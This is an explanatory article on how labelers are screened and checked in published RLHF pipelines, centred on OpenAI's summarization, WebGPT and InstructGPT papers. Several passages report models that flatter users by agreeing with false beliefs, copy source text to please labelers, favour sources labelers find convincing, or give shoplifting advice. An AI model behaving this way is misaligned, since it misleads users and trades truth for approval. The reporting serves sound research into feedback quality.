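# How labelers are screened and checked in published RLHF pipelines

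## What do labelers do in RLHF, and how can their work be checked?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgments of its output. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Because nobody has a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimize directly, developers pay people to write good answers and to pick the best of two or more answers from a model. Research papers call these people annotators, raters, crowdworkers or contractors; here, "labeler" covers them all.

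RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a continually revised textbook, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which also includes training models to imitate written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, at less than a cent per judgment, compared with a dollar or more for a person's. Human judgments are still valuable, and leading developers treat them as a competitive advantage.

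### From judgments to a trained model

OpenAI set out the standard procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. Labelers first write demonstrations, which are the answers they would want to given prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The model then produces several answers to one prompt, and a labeler ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI showed labelers four to nine answers at a time, because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs for little more effort than a single choice. It used the rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much labelers would like the answer.

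In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. It also subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from its starting version (the KL penalty), because heavy optimization against a learned score tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good.

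Most of a labeler's influence is therefore indirect. A comparison helps to set a scoring rule, and the rule then grades a great many answers that no labeler ever read. For a single comparison, the reward model learns by making this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeler preferred (w for "winner"), y_l is the one the labeler rejected, and r is the reward model's score for an answer to that prompt. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, in which σ of the score difference is the probability that a judge prefers the first item to the second. When the two answers have equal scores, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The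 loss falls to 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons.

The formula uses only the labeler's choice of answer and includes no separate measure of truth or quality. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives on screen, and all of them may be wrong.

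### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a user writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why. One answer corrects the mistake, while the other warmly agrees and supplies a reason. Suppose also that the labelers all know the correction is better, but each slips one time in five, through a misreading or a wrong click. A single label is then wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three labelers about 10% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 1%. Developers seldom buy eleven labels for one pair, but a reward model averages out slips in a similar way by learning from thousands of similar pairs. Because the correction wins 80% of the time, the model scores it log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points, above the other answer. The slips make this lead smaller, but the correction still ranks first.

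If labelers never make accidental errors, but 60% of them prefer an agreeable wrong answer and choose it, collecting more labels makes the result worse. A majority vote of eleven labelers picks the wrong answer 75% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 does so 98% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores the agreeable answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

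Reinforcement learning then widens the gap in favor of whichever answer is ahead. In the usual idealized account, it multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(β × lead), where β measures how hard the developer optimizes. If the language model starts out giving the two answers equally often, it gives the agreeable answer 60% of the time at β = 1, the same share as among the labelers, and 88% of the time at β = 5. Optimization helps in the first case, where β = 5 raises the correct answer's share to more than 99.9%.

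Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved general versions of this argument and tested for the effect in public reward models. (Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false.) For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that went along with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then drew several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, the kept answer became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment confirms the amplification, but it does not trace the reward models' preference for agreement to particular labelers; that link rests on the theory.

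Tests with artificial noise suggest that reward models can tolerate some random labeling error. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels scored 84.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models prefer the better answer. It scored 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half random, and 53.2% with all random, which is close to chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and performance followed much the same trend as without noise. Its explanation is that the errors average out, but only over a larger number of labels. This evidence suggests that developers can mostly make up for random error by paying for more labels.

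Unlike simulated mistakes, though, real ones cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), so the averaging works least well where a good judgment is hardest to get. In the RewardBench experiment, even evenly spread noise lowered scores most on the reasoning and difficult-conversation items, while scores on safety items barely changed.

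Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, state that labelers' errors cancel out in averaging only if they are independent of one another and center on a stable target. Averaging does not remove a lasting bias in one direction, even if the labelers never meet or influence each other. The two researchers suggest that fatigue or distress among people working under the same conditions could cause such a bias, but they have not yet tested this. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. But this only compares the two sources, and Lambert's book also lists flattery, length and formatting among the preferences that labelers pass on to models, often because the instructions don't mention them.

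### Before, during and after the work

A developer can act on these errors before anyone starts labeling, while the work is going on, and once the labels have arrived.

Before they start work, candidates take a test or show a qualification, and those who pass are hired. The developer may write and grade the test itself or leave it to a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages labelers for AI developers. Developers can also combine the two, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT when it found about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI but chose them with its own screening test.

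Once the work begins, much of the control is ordinary supervision. OpenAI says its researchers guided labelers through written instructions, direct feedback on specific examples and informal conversations. Formal quality control adds gold items and overlap items. A gold item has a label that the developer, or labelers it trusts, fixed in advance. Gold items are mixed unannounced into the ordinary tasks, and a labeler who misses too many may be retrained or dismissed. An overlap item goes to several labelers so that their answers can be compared. It needs no answer key, so it can be used even when nobody is sure of the answer, but disagreement alone doesn't show whether a labeler, the instructions or a hard question is the cause.

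Gold items are harder to write for RLHF than for tasks like labeling photographs of cats. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that each one must have a nearly certain answer, because a "wrong" answer to a question that divides careful people evenly is no sign of carelessness. Each must also look like the rest of the work, or labelers will save their effort for the gold items. They suggest using a few tens of gold items, up to a hundred. In their trial with 90 labelers, those who got every gold item right also labeled the other items more accurately than those who missed at least one. The gap was wider for disguised gold items than for obvious ones such as "please select the first option".

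Checking labelers against gold items, whose answers are already known, has two weaknesses. First, in Liu and colleagues' model, where labelers weigh pay against effort, a labeler who is sure of passing has a reason to reduce their effort until their performance is close to the pass mark. Second, a gold item can expose an error that labelers share only if its answer comes from a source that doesn't share it. Liu and colleagues chose as gold items the pairs on which an existing reward model was most confident, and suggested that experts could then vet them. If that reward model already favors flattery and the experts miss it, the gold answers will favor flattery too.

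Repeating items is a cheaper check. The developer shows a labeler an earlier item again without saying so and sees whether the answer changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For five labelers sharing 10,000 items, a 5% rate adds about $250 to a $5,000 budget. Labelers who contradict themselves too often warrant review or exclusion. The check catches random clicking but misses labelers who consistently prefer the more flattering answer.

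After delivery, the developer or the vendor can review a sample of the labels, correct labels or discard some. In the *Omni-Reward* project (2025), a small group of doctoral students labeled a test set for reward models. The team removed 15% of the items because the students could not agree on the better answer. It had already dropped another 23% because the written criteria for judging them were too vague or too narrow. Removing items on which labelers disagree does not catch those on which they all made the same mistake.

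The division of labor varies by contract. Lambert explains that the developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, then the vendor organizes the workforce and delivers labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. The vendor may also recruit and dismiss labelers, run the gold and overlap items, and do a first review. The developer then checks the data by trying it in training, and should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Liu and colleagues observe that a developer cannot tell from a finished model's performance which labeler was careless, because the model is trained on data from many sources.

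### Measuring agreement

Developers most readily publish the agreement rate, which is the share of overlap items on which two people, or a labeler and a researcher, give the same label. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which the paper compares with 73% among researchers on an earlier summarization project.

A raw percentage flatters the labelers, since two people choosing at random between two answers will agree half the time. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, therefore advise against percent agreement and in favor of measures that correct for chance. The best known, for two labelers, is Cohen's kappa:

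kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

"Observed" is the agreement rate, and "chance" is the agreement rate that random answers would produce. If labelers agree on 73% of two-way choices and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, which is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

When one of two labels is much more common, labelers can agree well over 50% of the time by chance. If two labelers each mark 90% of answers as harmless and the rest as harmful, they would agree 82% of the time by labeling at random at those rates (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 85% therefore looks excellent but gives a kappa of only 0.17. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that avoids this sharp drop, and it comes to 0.82 for the same data. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with any number of labelers, even if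 each has seen only some of the items. A published coefficient means little unless the developer also names the measure and reports how often each label occurred.

Estimating accuracy from agreement requires further assumptions. If every item had one right answer, and two labelers erred equally often and independently, 73% agreement would imply that each was right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). The inference fails if their errors are not independent. For example, two labelers who always choose the more flattering answer will agree on every item, with a kappa of 1, even when that answer is wrong.

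Labelers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Kraus and Kroll separate tasks with a single true answer, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, from tasks that draw on people's own beliefs and experience, where differences between labelers may be worth keeping. Comparisons of model answers often involve both, so pressing labelers toward consensus can do harm. Kraus and Kroll cite a case from television research in which a UCLA team worked hard to get consistent ratings of violence in programs and succeeded, but the ratings put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

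## How did OpenAI check labelers before InstructGPT?

Before InstructGPT, OpenAI described its checks on labelers in four papers from 2019 to 2021. In the earliest project, a data vendor tested the labelers. More than half the time, those who passed chose a different answer than OpenAI's researchers did. In the later projects, the researchers trained and supervised labelers themselves and judged them largely by how often the two groups agreed.

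### Hidden tests run by a vendor (2019)

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction in a cheerful style, continuing one in a vividly descriptive style, summarizing news articles, and summarizing Reddit posts. Labelers, who worked through the vendor Scale AI, picked the best of four outputs. OpenAI gave Scale written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labeled.

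Scale AI ran the quality control. It first taught the task to a small number of labelers it already trusted, who judged a large set of outputs from the original model. When several labelers picked the same output, Scale AI kept the item and that answer as a gold item. It then mixed the gold items, unmarked, into its freelancers' work. Scale AI used a statistical model to track how well each freelancer did on them, and the share of gold items a freelancer received depended partly on how confident Scale AI was in that person's work. It removed freelancers who did badly and discarded their data.

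This testing took a lot of labor that the published totals leave out. Ziegler and colleagues report using 5,000 comparisons for a style task and 60,000 for a summarization task, but they did not count answers to gold items or discarded work. They write that for a short training run, finding good labelers can easily take more answers than the training itself, although a vendor can spread that work over several projects by keeping good labelers.

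Labelers were asked to pick the best of four outputs partly because this made poor work easier to detect than an earlier version of the task, which asked for a score from 1 to 10. Two good labelers often used that scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. If most outputs deserved a 7 or an 8, a freelancer could also get past the filter with a simple strategy, such as always answering 7.

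Even so, the test had several weaknesses. Its answer key came from Scale AI's trusted labelers, so the test could not reveal a misunderstanding that freelancers shared with them. Scale AI sometimes compared labels with a small number from the researchers, which could reveal one. The test also overrepresented clear cases, because Scale AI kept only items on which several people agreed, while much of the real work consisted of close calls between similar outputs. The gold items showed outputs from the original model, so they looked less and less like the ordinary items as training changed the model.

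The speed of data collection made quality control harder. For its main summarization runs, OpenAI collected labels while the model was still training, so that people always judged recent outputs. Labels typically came back in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). By the time the gold items showed that a freelancer was labeling poorly, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. OpenAI often discovered a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

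### Whose standard did the 2019 labelers share?

Throughout the project, Scale AI gave 5% of the items to five different labelers. Afterward, the researchers sampled 100 of these items from two of the tasks, and two researchers labeled each one. Labelers choosing at random among four outputs would agree 25% of the time. On the Reddit task, two labelers agreed 46% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.28.

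| Who is compared | Cheerful style: agreement | Kappa | Reddit summaries: agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2% | 0.17 | 46% ± 2% | 0.28 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5% | 0.25 | 38% ± 5% | 0.17 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5% | 0.49 | 61% ± 5% | 0.48 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which has the fuller breakdown. The main text contradicts it, giving the 38% and 46% as rates between researchers and labelers.

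Even the researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of items, because choosing the best of four flawed summaries is often a matter of judgment. Ziegler and colleagues note that this made poor labelers hard to spot quickly, since honest labelers were inconsistent too.

On the Reddit task, the labelers agreed with one another more than with the researchers. Carelessness alone would produce the opposite pattern. If each labeler chose as a researcher would with probability p and otherwise picked at random, the kappa between a labeler and a researcher would be p times the kappa between two researchers. The kappa between two labelers would be p² times that between two researchers, because both labelers would have to be paying attention to the same item.

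The results for the cheerful style roughly fit this account. The researcher-labeler rate implies a p of about 0.51, which predicts that two labelers will agree 35% of the time, close to the actual 38%. For the Reddit summaries, p is about 0.36, which predicts 30% agreement between labelers, far below the actual 46%. Raising the researcher-labeler rate by twice its margin of error, to 48%, still gives a prediction of only 40%.

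The sample is small, and the gap between 46% and 38% is not conclusive by itself. But the most likely explanation is that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers did not. OpenAI suspected that labelers chose summaries that copied sentences from the source because this let them work faster. The models trained on their choices learned to copy.

### Training labelers to match researchers (2020)

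In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and a different way of managing labelers. They defined a good summary as one they themselves would judge good, and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons on their own. They also switched from collecting labels during training to sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining the models between batches, which left time for checks.

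OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the project through Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge, according to its *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. It paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they compared, so they had no direct incentive to rush.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. They listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching the post's style. They told labelers that there was no fixed rule for trading these off, and that they would learn the right balance through practice and feedback.

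New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, OpenAI immediately told them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. It kept the labelers who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers, but did not publish either minimum. Because candidates received feedback during training, passing showed that they could learn to make the researchers' choices, but not that they would have made them without that feedback.

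In the main labeling work, labelers read two summaries before seeing the post and wrote down what they took each one to mean. This brought out ambiguities that someone who had already read the post could easily miss. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale that recorded their choice and their confidence in it.

Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's work came from a shared pool. OpenAI used agreement on these shared comparisons as a crude measure of quality, and could show labelers where they had disagreed. The majority vote of three labelers agreed with the researchers more often than a single label did, but OpenAI usually preferred to spend its budget on more comparisons.

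The researchers occasionally labeled the same items as the labelers and calculated how often each labeler agreed with them. They also used these items to find, for each labeler, the confidence level above which that person's choices should match the researchers' 80% of the time. One labeler's slight preference might be as reliable as another's strong one. The researchers compared candidate reward models using only labels above these thresholds.

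Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements with researchers in video calls. OpenAI kept good labelers throughout the project and dismissed the weakest.

The researchers also watched for drift, a gradual change in labelers' standards as they gain experience or as new people join. In most batches, labelers compared summaries by Reddit users with summaries from the same kind of model, one trained only to imitate human-written summaries. A change in how often they preferred the model's summaries would probably have meant that their standards had changed, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This check can't detect a bias that labelers have had from the start.

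### How close did they come?

On the comparisons that the researchers had labeled most, labelers agreed with researchers 77% ± 2% of the time (kappa 0.54), and researchers agreed with each other 73% ± 4% of the time (kappa 0.46). The difference is within the margin of error, so labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

In 2019, the corresponding kappas for Reddit summaries were 0.17 and 0.48. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the earlier labelers chose among four summaries and Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison that either person called a tie. Still, the researchers' agreement with each other had hardly changed, so an easier task probably doesn't explain the labelers' improvement. The screening test can't be assumed to explain all of it either, because OpenAI also changed the training, pay, supervision and timing at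 the same time and did not test the changes separately.

The 77% also comes from a favorable part of the data, in which one model wrote both summaries. Across all the comparisons used for training, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% ± 3% of the time and found that labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A developer could therefore raise its published agreement rate by measuring it on easier pairs, without improving its labelers.

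Researchers' agreement with each other varied in the same way, from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. It reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion may have helped them notice details that one of them had missed, or agree on how much each quality should count. The 95% figure suggests that most of the disagreements were not fixed differences in taste, but it doesn't measure independent agreement, because one person may have given way to another.

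In one of the harder published examples, a bride is anxious about shopping for a dress without her mother and has trouble with her bridal party. The first summary mentions both problems but wrongly states that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The second mentions only her fear that she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Labelers chose the first by four to three. The instructions ranked essence above accuracy but did not specify how to weigh a gain in one against a lapse in the other.

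Labelers who disagree with researchers aren't always wrong, so counting every disagreement as an error can penalize careful reading. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the article's human-written summary, and OpenAI's researchers thought the labelers were wrong. Trained labelers showed the same preference in 2020. This time the researchers examined 143 comparisons, found 20 in which labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences, and judged the labelers' explanations sensible. In 13 of the 20, the human-written summary omitted a key point, often because its writer had assumed that readers could see the headline. In 10 of the 20, it included information that was not in the article.

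Stiennon and colleagues accepted that researchers were suitable judges of summaries but doubted that they would be for more contested tasks. They wrote that developers working on those tasks should include people from the groups a model affects, both in defining good behavior and as labelers.

### Second opinions on book summaries (2021)

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied a similar process to whole novels, with many of the same labelers. Their model summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. Labelers judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was based on, so they did not have to read the whole book.

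The project added a form of peer review in which a second labeler often gave detailed feedback on a completed task, and the first labeler could respond. Unlike an agreement rate, a response can show whether the first labeler made a mistake, the reviewer misread the passage, or the instructions allowed both answers.

For the final evaluation, OpenAI had two labelers read each of 40 recent books in full, which took more than 12 hours per book on average. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time about the relative quality of the model's summaries. In the step-by-step work, they agreed less when they found the source text less coherent, which was often made up of the model's own earlier summaries.

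### Checking answers against their sources (2021)

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what it found. Contractors took about 10 minutes for each comparison of answers, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI first hired freelancers through Upwork, then hired more contractors through the vendor Surge AI.

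Candidates did a few hours of paid trial work, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparison tasks and gave the same tasks to every labeler. This let them track how often each labeler agreed with the researchers and with the other labelers.

Nakano and colleagues tried to reduce disagreement by breaking each comparison into steps. A labeler first decided whether the question made sense, then read one of the two answers, rated how trustworthy its sources were, and marked how well the sources supported each claim and whether the claim was relevant. The labeler did the same for the other answer, then compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. For most of the project, OpenAI required every step on only 10% of tasks. On the rest, labelers could skip everything except the overall verdict, which was the only part OpenAI used in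 training.

Labelers counted a claim as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge, and they did not research the facts independently. This made the task less subjective, but it also let two labelers agree on an answer whose sources gave a one-sided picture. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that the method rewards a model for picking sources that labelers will find convincing.

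The final agreement rates for WebGPT were 74% between researchers and labelers and 73% between labelers. These look similar to the 2020 rates, but OpenAI had previously excluded ties, whereas for WebGPT it counted half an agreement when only one person called a tie. If two people agree on 60 comparisons, disagree on 20, and differ on another 20 only because one of them calls a tie, the earlier method gives 75% agreement and the WebGPT method gives 70%.

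OpenAI also looked for problems that agreement rates could miss. It surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks and asked, among other things, what shortcuts they had found to work faster. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that testing a model on the same pool of labelers who trained it shows only that the model has learned to please that pool. For one evaluation, OpenAI brought in new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions, and they preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

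WebGPT's training data came from 56 contractors, but five of them produced about half of it. Each of the five therefore produced about a tenth of the data on average, so one person's habits, such as a preference for long answers, could noticeably affect the reward model. An average that counted all 56 contractors equally could look good even if one of the five was unreliable. For the 2020 project, OpenAI had weighted its estimate for the training data by how much each labeler contributed, so labelers' errors counted in proportion to their share of the data.

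## How did OpenAI screen the labelers for InstructGPT?

Labelers on OpenAI's earlier projects each judged one kind of text, such as summaries or answers with sources. InstructGPT's labelers mostly judged answers to requests people had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. Users asked for stories, advertisements, explanations of code and advice, and some requests were sexual, violent or political. OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the InstructGPT models had become the default on its commercial service for developers, so the labelers' choices also affected paying customers.

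OpenAI wanted labelers who could recognize potentially harmful output and were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups. It designed a screening test to measure those abilities and used it to choose a team of about 40.

### The four criteria

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes, in an appendix, the four criteria OpenAI's researchers used to assess candidate labelers. The researchers wrote the reference answers for the screening themselves.

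| Criterion | What candidates did | How OpenAI scored it | Soft cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging sensitive content | Marked which prompts and answers were sensitive | Agreement with the researchers' labels | 75% |
| Ranking answers | Ranked several model answers to a user's prompt by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Answering sensitive prompts | Wrote answers to a small set of prompts that called for nuance | Average of the researchers' ratings, from 1 to 7 | 6 |
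| Range of sensitive topics | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | Researchers' judgment | None |

OpenAI defined sensitive text as anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political content. A polite question about abortion could therefore count as sensitive.

OpenAI used the fourth criterion to build a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content about many different groups. It said it could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates what they felt able to judge. Their answers measured confidence rather than skill, and OpenAI did not report comparing them with the flagging results for the same groups. A candidate comfortable judging speech about a group that nobody else had named would add more to the team than one who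 repeated the others' lists.

OpenAI acknowledged that its final choice of labelers was subjective. It looked for people who did well on all four criteria and treated the numerical cut-offs as guides. The researchers selected labelers from anonymized data, so they didn't see candidates' names, though they may still have been able to infer something about a person's background from the cultural groups that person listed as familiar.

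It is hard to tell how demanding the cut-offs were. An average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers looks strict, since a candidate who got a single 4 needed two 7s to make up for it. The 75% agreement cut-off for flagging could be strict or trivial, depending on what share of the items were sensitive, which OpenAI did not publish. If only a quarter were, a candidate could reach 75% by flagging nothing. If half were, and the candidate flagged half, 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5.

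OpenAI gave candidates detailed instructions for the rankings but did not explain how it calculated agreement. It most likely counted pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a candidate who swaps two neighboring answers still agrees with the researchers on five of the six, or 83%. If so, the cut-off was slightly higher than the 73% agreement among OpenAI's own researchers in the 2020 summarization project. Either the test items were clearer than those summaries, or OpenAI was asking candidates to agree with its researchers more often than the researchers had agreed with each other.

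Three of the four criteria concerned sensitive content, which by OpenAI's count appeared in only 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts. "Closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a supplied article, made up 19.4%. In these tasks, an answer should add no information beyond what it was given. None of the criteria separately tested whether a candidate would notice an invented fact. The ranking exercise might have tested this, but only if it included answers with invented facts and the researchers' own rankings penalized them.

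OpenAI wrote that it was aligning the model partly to its researchers' preferences, because they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled edge cases. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, likewise reads the screening test mainly as a way to find people who would extend the researchers' own judgment.

### Who joined, and what they did

About half of the team answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of the 19 respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree. None identified as Middle Eastern or as Indigenous American. People can recognize hostile speech about groups they don't belong to, so we can't tell from these figures whether the fourth criterion produced the coverage OpenAI wanted. The topics and groups that the successful candidates had named would be more informative, but OpenAI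 did not publish them.

OpenAI trained new labelers for the project during onboarding. They then worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI kept the team small so that it could communicate closely with labelers who did the job full-time.

For each prompt, a labeler tried to work out what the user wanted, and skipped the task if the user's intent was very unclear or the task required expertise the labeler lacked. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or contained made-up information. The labeler then ranked all the answers, and OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

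The screening test did not assess prompt writing, although labelers also wrote many of the prompts. Their prompts account for 11,295 of the 12,725 used to train the model on demonstrations, but this count includes groups of prompts that OpenAI generated from a single instruction by varying the accompanying examples.

Most comparisons went to only one labeler because using more would have cost too much. This made the choice of labelers more important, since a mistake usually had no second label to reveal it.

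### Changing the instructions

The researchers revised the labelers' instructions throughout the project as they gave feedback, found confusing passages and better understood what they wanted to measure. OpenAI had set out to hire people who were good at spotting potential harm, and at first it asked labelers to mark answers that were "potentially harmful". It dropped the question because even these labelers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the answer. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

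A larger change was in how labelers handled conflicts between helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. While producing training data, they put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were "what we really care about". It left the harder problem of training a model to refuse some requests for later work.

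The final instructions let labelers make an exception and rank the more helpful answer higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

In one of OpenAI's published examples, InstructGPT was asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught and gave a list of suggestions. OpenAI attributed this to the emphasis on helpfulness in its training data. The screening test measured how well candidates could notice sensitive content, not how much weight they should give it when ranking answers, which was set by the labeling instructions. A labeler with an excellent score on sensitive prompts could therefore have ranked such an answer first while following the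 instructions correctly.

Instructions can also give a whole team the same bias. OpenAI told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and it suspects this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. A cannonball fired directly at a pumpkin at high speed would very probably make it explode, but when someone asked what would happen, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Choosing labelers who agree with the researchers doesn't prevent this kind of bias, because the researchers wrote the instruction.

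Because the priorities switched, the reward model learned from rankings made under one rule, while people judged the finished model under another. A good result in the final evaluation is therefore reassuring about the model, but readers can't tell from it how the same labelers weighed truth against helpfulness in the training data.

### The labelers who took no test

OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, without screening them, to test whether people who had produced none of the training data would also like the model's answers. These "held-out" labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

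OpenAI's agreement figures allow a comparison between labelers who passed the screening test and labelers who never took it, although OpenAI did not design this as a trial of the test. The training labelers, who had passed, agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time, and the held-out labelers, who had not taken the test, agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. The NeurIPS version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports the same figures and states that error bars throughout are 95% confidence intervals. If that applies to these margins, the gap is 4.7 points, give or take about 2, which is too large to be explained by which comparisons OpenAI happened to sample.

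The unscreened labelers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did, which suggests that few of them were clicking at random. Suppose everyone did the same amount of work and the careful labelers agreed with one another on 80% of two-way choices. Random clickers could then make up only about 5% of the unscreened group, given its overall agreement rate of 77.3%. Even if the careful labelers always agreed, random clickers could make up no more than about a quarter. OpenAI apparently did not need its screening test to get attentive workers from these vendors.

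The test may still have been useful. It selected people for their agreement with researchers, while the published rates measure how often labelers agreed with one another. These can differ: on the Reddit summaries in 2019, labelers agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. OpenAI did not report how often either group agreed with the researchers once the work had begun, so its figures don't show whether the group with the higher rate was better or just had stronger shared habits.

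The two groups' agreement rates may also come from different work. Held-out labelers only evaluated models, whereas training labelers also ranked answers for the reward model. Most of those answers came from models trained on demonstrations alone, so they were probably similar in quality and hard to rank. The evaluations included much easier comparisons. Training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and two people who each did so would agree on 74.5% of such pairs even if they chose independently. OpenAI did not specify which comparisons it used to calculate the agreement rates. If the training labelers' rate includes the reward model's data, harder comparisons and different instructions could explain some or all of the gap.

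The screening may also have worked as intended and lowered agreement. OpenAI sought people who were alert to offense and familiar with different cultural groups. Such people might notice more problems in an answer and disagree more about how serious those problems were. This is speculation, but given OpenAI's stated aims for the test, a higher agreement rate is a poor measure of its success.

OpenAI's comparison of its screened labelers with the held-out group can't show whether screening improved InstructGPT, because OpenAI used no labels from the held-out group for training. A proper trial would have assigned candidates at random to be screened or not, or hired some who failed the screening. It would then have given everyone the same items and instructions and trained a model on each group's labels.

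In a separate experiment, OpenAI tested how well reward models predict the choices of labelers whose data they were not trained on. It divided its training labelers into five groups that had produced roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. It repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they were trained on 72.4% ± 0.4% of the time, and those of the left-out group 69.6% ± 0.9% of the time.

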